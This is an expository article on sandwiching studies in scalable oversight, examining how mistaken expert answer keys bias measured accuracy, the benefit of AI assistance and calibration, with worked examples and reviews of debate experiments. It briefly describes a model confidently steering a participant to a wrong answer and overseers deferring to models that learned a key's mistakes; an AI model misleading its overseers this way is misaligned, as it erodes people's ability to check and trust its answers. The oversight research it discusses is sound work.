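# Model-assisted overseers who rightly reject a mistaken expert answer in sandwiching studies

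## What a sandwiching study measures and where its answer key comes from

A sandwiching study is an experiment in which non-experts supervise an AI model more capable than they are, and experts or expert-written answers show how well they did. The name refers to the model's level of ability, between that of the people who supervise it and that of the experts who check the outcome. Researchers run these studies to work on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. They usually report the percentage of questions the non-experts answered correctly with and without the model's help.

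A sandwiching study counts an answer as correct when it matches the experts' answer. Experts make mistakes, and a non-expert consulting a capable model will sometimes notice one and rightly reject the expert answer. The researchers then score that person as wrong. Few oversight studies report such cases directly, so much of the evidence about them comes from audits of AI benchmarks, from medical annotation and from research on diagnostic tests.

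### The three parties

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on risks from advanced AI, proposed the design in 2021. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, first turned it into a working protocol in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). The non-experts, or overseers, understand the task and make an honest effort, but lack some skill or knowledge it requires. The model has most of what the task requires but doesn't reliably use it when simply asked. The experts can do the task and tell whether others have done it well.

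Their illustration, taken from Cotra, is medical advice. A large language model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, but also a great deal of debunked research and amateur writing on the internet. The study would test whether a group of non-clinicians can get the model to give only appropriate advice, without consulting clinicians or medical texts. The group might accept only answers that the model gives consistently and backs with reasonable-sounding evidence. At the end, clinicians judge whether the group succeeded.

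The ban on expert help makes this a test of oversight. The overseers are in roughly the position everyone would be in if a model surpassed the best human specialists. They have a capable adviser they can't fully trust, and no sure way to check any particular decision. In the experiment, though, experts can check the overseers' work. Bowman and colleagues describe two loops. In the inner loop, the overseers work with the model until they are convinced that it performs well, and the experts then compare it with a model trained under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers revise the oversight method and try again. They hope to find a method that gets the inner loop right on the first attempt, because nobody could run the outer loop for a model that surpassed all experts.

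The study design therefore depends on the experts. Bowman and colleagues assume that expert evaluation represents "an upper bound on the quality of supervision signal we can provide". This could mean only that experts are the best judges available across many questions, which allows them to get some wrong. But each question is scored separately, and an overseer is marked wrong whenever she disagrees with the expert. That scoring assumes the expert is right on every question, which is a much stronger claim than the weaker reading supports.

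### A fixed key in place of live experts

For their own experiment, Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design. They let participants talk to the model but not retrain or inspect it. They also replaced the live experts with the stored answers to two existing question sets, and scored participants against this reference, or answer key.

The second change makes a study far cheaper to run, but Bowman and colleagues note that without experts on hand they could not easily measure the best performance an expert could have drawn from the model. Another drawback matters more when the key is mistaken. A live expert who reviews an overseer's work can see the quotation or calculation behind an unexpected answer, and may realise that her own answer was wrong. When the key is only a stored letter such as "C", every disagreement counts against the overseer unless somebody goes back to the question.

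MMLU, one of the two sets, contains multiple-choice questions drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other, QuALITY, tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but Bowman and colleagues gave participants five minutes. The "expert" on QuALITY is a fluent reader with enough time, while on MMLU the expert would be a lawyer, a physicist or another specialist, depending on the question.

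The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which Anthropic had fine-tuned on human feedback to be helpful in conversation. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited five participants for each task. Each answered 100 questions with the assistant and a separate 100 without it or any other outside resource. The interface did not pass the question to the model automatically, so participants had to decide what to ask. They could reset the conversation whenever they suspected that the model was generating justifications for an earlier mistake. They also stated their confidence in each answer.

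Bowman and colleagues analysed four of the five participants per task. They excluded the fifth, who had done far better than the rest without any help (84% against 57% on MMLU, 89% against 49% on QuALITY) and had beaten the model's best result. That person therefore did not lack what the model could supply. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusion creates a selection effect that makes it harder to observe cases in which assistance fails to help. It may also make mistaken answer keys less likely to be caught, because the people who know the most are presumably the most likely to notice them.

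| Condition | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Participants alone, pooled vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, plain prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with model, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with model, pooled vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Expert figure used for comparison | 90.0% | 93.5% |

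The pooled vote combines the four participants' answers and gives more weight to confident ones. In the best prompting method, the model wrote out its reasoning twenty times and answered from the version that a separate scoring model rated highest. Assisted participants scored about 18 points higher on MMLU and 28 points higher on QuALITY than they did unassisted, and about 10 points higher than the model on both tasks. A later reanalysis of these data examines how much of that gain the participants contributed.

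In the last row of the table, the QuALITY figure comes from people who read the stories without a time limit, but the MMLU figure of 90% is an estimate. The benchmark's creators hypothesised that a committee of experts would score about that much, and Bowman and colleagues knew of no other reported scores by human annotators. The gap between 78% and 90% therefore compares a measured score for assisted overseers with an estimated score for experts. If experts would disagree with the answer key on one question in ten, either the experts or the key would be wrong on those questions, but a study that uses the key in place of experts and scores everyone against it always treats the key as correct.

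### Who writes the key

The MMLU answers presumably come from whoever wrote the practice tests, and few people had checked them by answering the questions themselves. Bowman and colleagues believed they were the first to try having human participants do so. In pilot runs they found recurring formatting errors. The benchmark's maintainers fixed the most systematic of these, and the experiment used the corrected version of 30 August 2022. Later audits found errors in the answers as well.

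Researchers can also build an answer key from scratch, as in a recent legal experiment, though it is not called sandwiching. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI assistant that helps reviewers check debt-collection cases in which the creditor asks to win by default, typically because the defendant never responded. Among the 66 law students who took part, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average legal requirement than those without it.

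Worledge and colleagues worked with judges and court attorneys to write detailed guidelines for what counted as accurate. A lawyer on the team then trained law-student research assistants to apply them. Three assistants annotated each case independently, and the answer that at least two gave became the "gold label". Before that vote, the annotators agreed on 88% to 97% of cases for five of the seven requirements. They agreed on all cases for the other two, where nobody found a fault.

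Raw agreement flatters a key when nearly every case passes, because two people who mostly write "satisfied" will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p* is the observed agreement and *c* the agreement that chance alone would produce, then

κ = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

On one requirement, about the balance of the debt when the original lender wrote it off, the annotators agreed 92% of the time, but kappa was only 0.50. Solving for *c* gives about 0.84, so chance alone would have produced most of that agreement. Across the five requirements, kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.77, which Worledge and colleagues class as moderate to substantial. They thought the rates could be improved, so they added the third annotator. A vote of three removes many individual mistakes, but it can't correct a misreading that the guidelines cause in all three annotators.

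It would have been easier to use the court's own past decisions as the answer key, but the researchers rejected them because the court had made them under heavy time pressure. That looks like the right choice. The court had granted judgment in all 188 cases in the sample. According to the gold labels, 4% had defects that should have blocked the judgment altogether, 10% called for a smaller award and 32% needed an amendment first. If the court's decisions had been the key, a student who spotted one of those defects would have lost a mark. Court attorneys have more expertise than law students, but the researchers estimated that the attorneys had about four minutes per case, while the annotators spent an average of 14.1 minutes.

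*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) still uses the original design, with an expert evaluator. It studies how a person without software expertise can steer a strong model towards a professional specification for a website. The method breaks the job into a tree of small choices, and the user answers selection or ranking questions at each branch. The score is the share of a target specification's requirements that the finished document meets. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the writer, that share was 0.359 under free-form conversation and 0.554 under the new method. Zhou and colleagues call the expert's assessment an "approximate upper bound", a slightly more cautious phrase than the one from 2022.

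Language models fill most of the expert's role in this study. They wrote the target specifications from real websites and broke them down into requirements, another model judged most of the results, and yet another played the user in most runs. One hired non-expert worked through ten cases, and human judges scored some of the finished websites. As evidence that the judging is sound, Zhou and colleagues report that three different models agreed with each other at rates of 0.87 to 0.90, and that human annotators found only 0.5% of the requirements unreasonable. The human check is stronger evidence than the agreement among models, because the models could all miss the same things. Neither measures how often an expert reading the same document would have overruled the judge.

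### Four reasons for a mismatch

All the percentages so far are measured accuracy, the share of overseer answers that match the reference. What a study of oversight is really after is true accuracy, the share of answers that are correct whatever the reference says. The two can come apart because an overseer's answer can differ from the key for four different reasons. An invented question shows all of them:

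> At what temperature, in degrees Celsius, does pure water boil at sea level?

Suppose the key gives 100 °C and the overseer, after a muddled exchange with the model, answers 90 °C. This is an overseer mistake, because the question has a determinate correct answer and the key gives it but the overseer doesn't. It is the only one of the four that a sandwiching study is designed to count.

Suppose the answer key gives the boiling point of water at sea level as 212 °C because whoever typed it copied the Fahrenheit figure. The overseer answers 100 °C, and the researchers mark her wrong. This is a reference error, meaning that the question has a determinate correct answer and the reference gives a different one. In such a case, an overseer rightly rejects an expert answer.

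Without the words "at sea level", a question about the boiling point of water is ambiguous because its wording allows more than one defensible answer. An overseer thinking of a city in the high Andes can defend 88 °C, and the key's answer of 100 °C is still defensible. A mismatch on such a question therefore doesn't show that either answer is mistaken.

Finally, if the wording and the correct key are restored and the overseer writes "one hundred degrees", a script that compares strings of characters finds no match with "100 °C". This is a marking error, because the scoring treats the two answers as different although they agree in substance.

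When the overseer's answer differs from the key, both can be wrong, as when the key gives 212 °C and the overseer says 90 °C. They can also share an error. If the model persuades the overseer that the answer is 212 °C, her answer matches the faulty key and is marked correct. This raises measured accuracy, and a search through the disagreements will not find the error.

How common each cause is depends on the kind of task. Multiple-choice questions nearly eliminate marking errors, since the overseer submits a letter. Marking errors are more likely with the website specifications, because a judge has to decide whether a differently worded paragraph meets a requirement. Ambiguity is harder to eliminate. Bowman and colleagues describe their setting as one of "unambiguous multiple-choice questions", which seems overstated. One of the MMLU dialogues they print is about why the sociologist Max Weber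 held that all knowledge is "value-relevant". The answer marked correct is that theorists interpret the world through their own values, but a sociologist could plausibly defend another option, that knowledge refers to people and their values.

Ambiguity is a bigger problem in the research tasks that scalable oversight is ultimately meant for. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that methods that split a hard task into easier pieces assume that a single person can judge each piece clearly and correctly. Experts will still disagree about some pieces, such as how much a given experiment reveals about whether a new AI agent is secretly scheming against its developers. Splitting the task still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole. But when competent experts disagree, an answer key written by one of them is that expert's opinion, and an overseer whose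 answer differs from it has not obviously made a mistake.

Overseers do make mistakes, and Bowman and colleagues print an example. The question was which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment by Lewin, Lippitt and White. The participant sensibly put each option to the model as a separate true-or-false statement, resetting the conversation each time. The model confidently denied that authoritarian leadership had produced the most work and credited more participative styles. The participant chose "democratic", but the answer key lists "authoritarian".

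After every question, the interface showed participants the keyed answer so that they could learn which techniques worked. Bowman and colleagues flag this as a departure from proper sandwiching, since real oversight offers no such feedback. If the key was wrong, a participant who had rightly rejected it would learn to distrust a technique that had worked. The damage was probably small, because accuracy in the assisted condition rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work, so the feedback seems to have taught participants little.

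On 84 MMLU questions, the pooled vote of the assisted participants reached the highest confidence the scale allowed, and it matched the key on 81% of them. The key disagreed on the other 16 or so. Bowman and colleagues list highly confident wrong judgements among the reasons not to rely on this method where the stakes are high, and the leadership question shows how a model can produce them. Most of the 16 are probably such judgements, but the 81% would be the same if several were errors in the key.

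## How a wrong key changes the measured benefit of assistance

Even a few wrong answers in the key can lower the measured benefit of assistance. Assisted and unassisted overseers are scored against the same key, but its errors cancel in the difference between their scores only if they lower both scores equally. An overseer with a capable model is more likely to find the true answer to a wrongly keyed question and be marked wrong for it, so the errors usually lower the assisted score more.

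### The size of the bias

Let *e* be the share of questions with a reference error. Three more numbers describe an overseer:

- *a* is her accuracy where the key is right.
- *r* is the chance that she gives the true answer where the key is wrong.
- *s* is the chance that she repeats the key's wrong answer there.

On a question with four options she can also pick an answer that is neither true nor in the key, so *r* and *s* need not add up to one. Her two scores are then

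measured accuracy = (1 − *e*)*a* + *es*

true accuracy = (1 − *e*)*a* + *er*

and measured accuracy falls short of true accuracy by *e*(*r* − *s*). A perfect overseer, who never repeats a mistake in the key, scores only 1 − *e*. It follows that anyone who scores higher than that has repeated some of the mistakes. If 6% of the keys are wrong, an overseer can reach 97% only by repeating at least half of them.

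This follows from how accuracy is calculated, whether or not the overseer's mistakes are related to the key's. In practice, researchers see only measured accuracy, and they can't split it into its parts without knowing which keys are wrong.

For the benefit of assistance, write 1 for the assisted condition and 0 for the unassisted one. If the share of wrong keys is the same in both, the measured benefit falls short of the true benefit by

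*e*[(*r*₁ − *s*₁) − (*r*₀ − *s*₀)].

The table works through a case with 1,000 questions, 60 of them wrongly keyed. All the inputs are invented.

| Invented example | Assisted | Unassisted |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, accuracy where the key is right | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| *r*, true answer where the key is wrong | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| *s*, key's wrong answer repeated | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Correct answers on the 940 sound questions | 846 | 564 |
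| True answers on the other 60, marked wrong | 48 | 27 |
| Shared errors on those 60, marked correct | 6 | 15 |
| Measured accuracy | 85.2% | 57.9% |
| True accuracy | 89.4% | 59.1% |

The measured benefit is 27.3 points, 3 points below the true benefit of 30.3. The wrong key distorts any analysis of the assisted overseers' failures much more. Researchers would mark 148 of these overseers' answers wrong, but 48 of those, nearly a third, are correct. For the unassisted overseers, 27 of the 421 answers marked wrong are correct, or about 6%. As overseers improve, they make fewer mistakes while the number of errors in the key stays the same, so the key's errors account for a growing share of the apparent failures.

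When a question has only two possible answers, anyone who doesn't repeat the wrong key must be right. Then *r* = 1 − *s*, and the shortfall is *e*(1 − 2*s*). To give a sense of how large the shortfall can get, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, examined four datasets that ask whether a text is factually consistent with its source. They found wrong labels on 6% to 21% of the sampled examples, and language models scored up to 15% higher after correction. These scores are for models working alone, and the corrected ones are probably somewhat too high. Experts rechecked a label only where the models had disagreed with it, so any errors that the models shared with the labels still count as correct answers.

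### When the model has learned the key's mistakes

Suppose instead that the assistant was trained on web pages containing the exam questions and the key's wrong answers, and that the overseers usually accept what it says. *a* is still 0.90, but *r* is now 0.20 and *s* is 0.70 (again invented). Measured accuracy is then 88.8% and true accuracy is 85.8%. Compared with the same unassisted group, the measured benefit is 30.9 points and the true benefit is 26.7, so the study overstates the benefit of assistance.

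When these overseers are compared with the assisted ones in the table, the group that resisted the key's mistakes scores 85.2% and the group that went along with them scores 88.8%, although the first group is actually 3.6 points more accurate. A researcher using these scores to choose between two oversight methods would pick the one that encourages deference.

The measured benefit of assistance is too high whenever *r* − *s* is smaller with the model than without it. This can happen even when *s* is below *r*, although the assisted score itself is too high only when *s* exceeds *r*. For example, with *r* at 0.50 and *s* at 0.40, assisted overseers find true answers more often than they repeat wrong ones, but the measured benefit is 29.1 points, compared with a true benefit of 28.5.

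Medical researchers have the same problem when they judge a new test against an imperfect reference test. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* explains that the new test's measured accuracy is commonly too low when the two tests make unrelated errors, and can be too high when their errors are strongly correlated. In a constructed example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, a new test detects 80% of real cases, while the reference test detects only half of them but never gives a false alarm. If the tests miss cases independently, the comparison yields the correct figure of 80%. If their results among the sick have a correlation of 0.4, it yields 96%, because the cases that the reference test detects are mostly ones that are also easy for the new test to detect.

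A sandwiching study resembles a comparison of two diagnostic tests against one reference, with unassisted and assisted overseers as the tests and the answer key as the reference. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, warn that an imperfect reference can bias the comparison as well as the estimated accuracy of each test. If the model drew on the same sources as whoever wrote the key, assisted overseers may be more likely than unassisted ones to repeat the key's mistakes, which would distort the measured benefit of assistance.

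Models have had the opportunity to learn the mistakes in MMLU's key, because its compilers took the questions from freely available online sources. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that such questions are reasonably common on the web, and that their model had therefore had some training on the task. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) applied a behavioural test for memorisation to six more recent models and flagged an average of 72.5% of the sampled MMLU questions. However, a model that has memorised a question has not necessarily memorised its keyed answer.

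The most direct evidence comes from *Are We Done with MMLU?*, an audit of the benchmark by Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024). They found that in professional law and formal logic, models matched the original key about as often on flawed questions as on sound ones, or more often. They suggest that the models may have memorised the answers. In both subjects, however, most of the flawed questions have more than one correct answer (11 of 18 in law, 9 of 13 in logic). A model can match the key on those by choosing one of the correct options, so this is weak evidence that models repeat the key's mistakes.

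Where a mistake arose also matters. Gema and colleagues describe cases in which the source gave the answer as B but MMLU recorded C. A model trained on the source would have seen the right answer, and only a model trained on MMLU would have seen the wrong one. A mistake in the source itself is more dangerous because a model could learn it from either the source or MMLU.

A model can even reproduce a key's mistakes without having seen the questions. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) tested 34 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On the mislabelled images for which human reviewers had agreed on a correction, NASNet, a large classifier, ranked first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small one, went from last to first. None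 of the classifiers had trained on these images. The larger ones may have learned systematic labelling patterns from the training data, or their designers may have tuned them to the original test labels.

The reversal is probably exaggerated. Northcutt and colleagues used a classifier from the same family as ResNet-18 to propose the corrections, and counted an image as correctable only when reviewers accepted the proposal. This method favours similar classifiers. The rankings barely changed over the whole test set. But the experiment shows that one classifier can score higher than another against a faulty key while giving worse answers on the faulty items.

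### Confidence and the gap to the experts

Sandwiching studies also measure whether overseers know when they are right. An overseer is well calibrated if, among the answers she gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. Bowman and colleagues grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On MMLU, this calibration error was 6 for people alone, 12 for people with the model and 18 for the assisted participants' pooled vote. With the model's help, average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while accuracy rose less.

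A wrong key can make a well-calibrated overseer look overconfident. If the assisted overseers in the table stated an average confidence of 89.4%, which is their true accuracy, the study would report them as 4.2 points overconfident. When overseers share the key's errors, the study can instead miss real overconfidence. The deferential group could state an average confidence of 88.8% and appear perfectly calibrated, despite being 3 points overconfident.

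Another common score, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. If an assisted overseer in the table is always more confident when she is right than when she is wrong, her AUC should be 1. The faulty key lowers it to about 0.83, assuming she is as confident in the 48 correct answers marked wrong as in her other correct ones. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025), which studies confidence estimates for language models, also finds that random errors in the correctness labels bias the AUC.

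The effect is larger still when researchers express the benefit as a share of the gap between unassisted overseers and experts. If the key stands in for the experts, it scores 100% because it is graded against itself. In the invented study, the gap is then 42.1 points, and assistance appears to close 65% of it. But the key is only 94% accurate, so the gap in true accuracy is 34.9 points, and assistance closes 87% of it. If live experts would have answered every question correctly, the true share would be 74%.

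The measured benefit of assistance depends heavily on the accuracy researchers assume for experts. Bowman and colleagues hypothesised that experts would score 90% on MMLU, and on that assumption the average assisted participant closed 55% of the gap to expert accuracy. If the expert score is set at 100%, the same results give 43%.

### What MMLU's error rate could have changed

Gema and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions in each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The experts traced questions to their original sources where possible, but also judged for themselves whether the answers given there were right. Weighting the subjects by size, Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are flawed, though most of those flaws are not reference errors.

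| Flaw | Share of MMLU | Consequence for scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear question or options | 2.91% | Usually an ambiguous question |
| More than one correct answer | 1.54% | An ambiguous question |
| Wrong answer in the key | 1.42% | A reference error |
| No correct answer among the options | 0.62% | Nobody can choose a correct answer, but anyone who matches the key gets a mark |

The invented example sets *e* at 0.06, which is close to the headline rate but more than four times the rate of wrong keys, 0.0142. If *e* were 0.0142 and everything else stayed the same, the measured benefit would be 29.4 points and the true benefit would be 30.1.

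The 1.42% figure may be slightly low. The experts assessed the wording before the key and recorded one type of flaw per question, so a badly worded question with a wrong key would count only as unclear. The experts also disagreed at times. In the five subjects where three people checked the same questions, Cohen's kappa for the type of flaw ranged from 0.64 to 0.96.

A later audit, *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), included 373 of the rechecked questions in its MMLU sample. The experts had labelled 9 of them, or 2.4%, as flawed. This shows how much the error rate can vary with the selection of questions, but it isn't an independent estimate of that rate because the labels come from Gema and colleagues.

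Wrong keys are much more common in some subjects than in others. The experts found 33 among 100 virology questions and 21 among 100 in college chemistry, but none in 29 of the 57 subjects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model released in 2024, matched the key on 60% of the virology questions, and on 91% after Gema and colleagues dropped the flawed ones. A sandwiching study that used the virology questions would have measured the benefit of assistance very poorly without a new key.

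Bowman and colleagues drew questions from across MMLU's validation set, which is smaller than the test set that Gema and colleagues checked. Applying the 1.42% here therefore assumes that the two sets are about equally reliable. At that rate, each of the study's two samples of 100 questions would contain one or two wrong keys on average. A given sample would have about a one in four chance of containing none and about a one in eighteen chance of containing four or more.

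Each wrong key could change a participant's score by at most one point. Wrong keys could produce the whole 18-point benefit only if at least 18 of the 200 questions had them, and if participants repeated the key's mistakes when they had the model and avoided them when they didn't. The expected number of wrong keys is about three, and the expected number of flawed questions of any kind is only 13. Wrong keys therefore cannot plausibly explain the benefit that Bowman and colleagues found, and very likely raised or lowered it by a point or two.

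Sampling error was a larger source of uncertainty than wrong keys. With only 100 questions, the standard error of the assisted participants' pooled score is about 4 points. Wrong keys would matter more in a study that found a two-point difference between two kinds of assistance.

Wrong keys also cannot account for the participants' overconfidence. One would expect six or seven flawed questions in a sample of 100. Even if all of them were among the 84 questions that the pooled vote answered most confidently, and the participants were right but marked wrong on every one, correcting the key would raise accuracy on those 84 only from 81% to about 89%, which is still too low for answers given with near-certainty.

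### Feedback from a wrong key

Participants saw the keyed answer after every question, so a wrong key could also lead them to believe that a right answer was wrong. It would be worse if the model had persuaded a participant of the key's wrong answer, because the interface would then confirm the error and she would have no reason to suspect it.

With one or two wrong keys in 100 questions, each participant would have received perhaps one false correction among nearly a hundred correct ones. But all four MMLU participants answered the same questions, so a wrong key would have misled them all on the same question, and pooling their votes would not have averaged out the effect. In a subject like virology, where a third of the keys are wrong, participants would have had little chance of learning which techniques work.

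Participants answered all the assisted questions before the unassisted ones. If mistaken feedback misled them about the model, it would therefore have affected only their assisted score, though a general loss of confidence could have carried over to the unassisted questions. For later studies, Bowman and colleagues planned to let participants practise on a different task from the scored one. Participants would then get no feedback on the scored questions, but the practice questions would also need a reliable key.

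## How to find the questions whose key may be wrong

Researchers who use only 100 or 200 questions should ask experts to recheck all of them if they can afford it. Often they can't, because a sample of 200 MMLU questions may run from virology to formal logic, and each specialist could check only a few. They can instead pick out the suspicious questions and send those to adjudication, a fresh review that decides whether the overseer, the reference, both or neither is right. A sandwiching study makes suspicious questions easier to find because several people and at least one model have already answered every question.

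### Overseers who reject the key

An obvious place to start is the questions where a confident overseer disagreed with the key, though most of these overseers will probably be wrong. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate, a variant of sandwiching in which two debaters defend opposite answers and a non-expert judge chooses between them. The questions were about QuALITY stories that the debaters had read and the judges hadn't. In debates between people, judges who were at least 95% confident disagreed with the key 12% of the time. When the researchers reviewed the judges' mistakes, they attributed only a few to the question or its key.

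A strict confidence threshold also overlooks hesitant overseers who are right. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with language models as the debaters. The human judges of debates were underconfident, matching the key more often than their stated confidence implied. An overseer's reasons are more useful than her confidence because a reviewer can quickly check a quotation or a calculation.

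The evidence that a key is wrong is much stronger when several overseers independently give the same answer against it. In the invented study of 1,000 four-option questions described earlier, assisted overseers are right on 90% of the correctly keyed questions and 80% of the 60 wrongly keyed ones.

Suppose three such overseers answer every question, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. When the key is right, the chance that all three pick the same wrong option is 3 × (0.1/3)³, or about 1 in 9,000. All three will agree on an answer that differs from the key on about 31 questions, and the key will be wrong on nearly all of those.

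However, overseers in a sandwiching study usually consult the same model. If they all copy its answer, three matching answers are no more evidence than one. The table shows what happens if the model is as accurate as a single overseer.

| How often all three copy the model | Questions on which all three give the same answer against the key | Share of these with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 31 | Over 99% |
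| On one question in five | 54 | 65% |
| Always | 148 | 36% |

If the overseers copy on one question in five, about a third of these cases are false alarms. If they always copy, the researchers learn no more from their agreement than from a single overseer's answer.

The judges in the experiment by Khan and colleagues also depended on a shared model, since copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued both sides of every debate. In 67% of the debate judgements that went against the key, the debater defending the keyed answer had chosen its quotations badly. Several judges who relied on the same weak case could easily reach the same wrong answer, even if the key was correct.

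Hiring more participants does little to solve this if they all use the same assistant. Researchers can recover some independence by giving a few overseers a different model, or by reading the transcripts to check whether the overseers reached their answer from different evidence. They can also use unassisted people's answers, but only if those people can do the task. In an annotation study by Nahum and colleagues, untrained crowd workers who judged whether texts were factually consistent barely agreed beyond chance, with a Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators) of 0.07. A majority vote among such workers is therefore weak evidence against a key.

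### Models that reject the key, and keys without reasons

Running several other models, preferably from different developers, on the questions costs little, and the results don't depend on the assistant the overseers used. In a benchmark audit, Nahum and colleagues gave each of four models four differently worded prompts for the same task. Agreement (Fleiss's kappa) was 0.71 among GPT-4's answers to the four prompts and 0.75 among those of Google's PaLM 2, but only 0.52 among the four models. The comparison is imperfect because two smaller models gave inconsistent answers across their own prompts. Still, it suggests that rewording a question for one strong model is a poor substitute for asking another model.

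Even models from different developers may have learned the same misconception, and so could all reject a correct key. Their agreement with a key is also weak evidence that it is right, because Nahum and colleagues point out that a model that has memorised a benchmark is more likely to repeat the benchmark's errors than detect them.

A missing rationale is another reason to review a key. This criterion is most useful when only some questions have explanations, since it would flag everything in a set like MMLU, where the key is just a letter. Where an explanation exists, a reviewer can check whether it supports the answer. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited MedCalc-Bench, a set of questions about medical scores. In one case, the stored working contained a physiologically impossible value for albumin,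 a blood protein, apparently because GPT-4 had confused it with haemoglobin. Someone who saw only the final score would have had to redo the calculation to notice. But a wrong answer can also have a persuasive explanation, so a key with an explanation may still be wrong.

### A random sample that includes agreements

Other models' answers may differ from a wrong key that the overseers accepted, but not if those models have learned the same mistake. Rechecking a random sample of the questions on which the overseers matched the key can catch errors that both the overseers and the other models missed. Without this check, researchers can't tell how many errors remain, and rechecking only the disagreements biases the corrected scores.

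The sample size needed depends on how often the overseers repeat the key's mistakes. In the invented study, an overseer matches the key on 852 questions, and both are wrong on 6 of them. A random sample of 100 matches would have only about an even chance of including at least one of the 6.

In the version where the model has learned the key's mistakes, 42 of the 888 matches are shared errors, so a random sample of 100 matches would include about five and would have less than a 1% chance of including none. Random sampling therefore works best when overseers defer to a model that repeats the key's errors, which is also when searching the overseers' disagreements with the key finds the fewest of its errors. If experts check 100 random matches and find no shared errors, the researchers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all matches are shared errors.

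### What debate studies recorded

Three debate studies from 2023 and 2024 reviewed judges' mistakes one by one. Newer models have long since surpassed the ones tested, so the error rates are mainly of historical interest. The reviews are still useful examples of how researchers can notice or overlook a wrong answer key.

Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. They tagged each wrong judgement with one or more causes. The tag "Bad Question" meant that the question had a false presupposition or that the keyed answer was plainly wrong. It applied to three of the 24 wrong judgements in debates between people (13%) and one of the 25 in consultancies with a human expert (4%). The tag doesn't separate wrong keys from other faulty questions or record whether the judge was right.

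A review of judgements marked wrong would probably miss some cases too, because the researchers asked judges to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct, and scored them on that. A judge who realised that the writer had made a mistake would score best by repeating it, and her answer would then match the key. Researchers could avoid this by asking overseers separately for the answer they believe is true and the answer they expect to find in the key.

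Michael and colleagues also asked the debaters, who had read the story, to rate the keyed answer after every debate, including those in which the judge had matched the key. On a five-point scale from definitely wrong to definitely correct, the debaters chose the midpoint 10% of the time and one of the two lowest ratings another 3% of the time. One debater in each pair had just argued against the key, which may have influenced the rating. Only three of the 154 debates between people (2%) were tagged "Bad Question". Much of the difference is probably due to disputable questions on which the judge matched the key.

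The researchers used these ratings to estimate the highest accuracy a judge could be expected to reach. They assumed a judge would have a 50% chance of being correct on each disputable question, which gave a ceiling of about 92.5%. In debates between people, judges were 84% accurate, so 16% of their judgements went against the key, but their accuracy was 8.5 points below the estimated ceiling. The true ceiling could be higher, because people can sometimes guess which answer the question writer intended.

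Khan and colleagues collected 953 human judgements in their main test, and 161 went against the key. For each of these, they read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story. Their list of causes has no category for a mistaken key. The closest categories are answers that are hard to demonstrate with quotations (26% of the wrong debate judgements) and answers that require large inferences or guesses beyond the text (14%). In both categories they treat the keyed answer as correct, but an answer that requires a guess beyond the text is a good candidate for rechecking.

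The test had 47 questions, each judged about 20 times, so a single wrong key could account for up to about 20 of the 161 apparent mistakes. When the researchers pooled several judges' answers to each question and weighted them by confidence, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. That leaves about one or two questions on which the pooled answer differed from the key. Rechecking those would have taken little time, but the judges had all relied on the same debater model, so the key could still have been right.

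In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used language models as both judges and debaters. They reviewed 24 debates in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles from the PrOntoQA set. The judge made a logical error in 11 of these, and poor debating caused the other mistake. The puzzles and their solutions come from formal rules, so the answer key is unlikely to be wrong.

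The other 12 errors came from TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit common falsehoods. Kenton and colleagues attributed six of them to ambiguity, because the debater defending the answer marked wrong had found a reading of the question that supported it. They attributed two to poor debating, two to an inattentive judge, one to a logical error and one to a lack of outside information. They blamed none on a mistaken key, but the six ambiguous cases may not have been errors by the judge. None of the three studies reports how many judges were right to reject the key.

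### How the questions had been screened

Wrong keys were probably rare in the two studies with human judges, because the researchers had screened the questions. Khan and colleagues kept a QuALITY question only if it met five conditions:

- Every reader who had unlimited time with the story chose the keyed answer.
- Fewer than half of the readers who had only 45 seconds with it did so.
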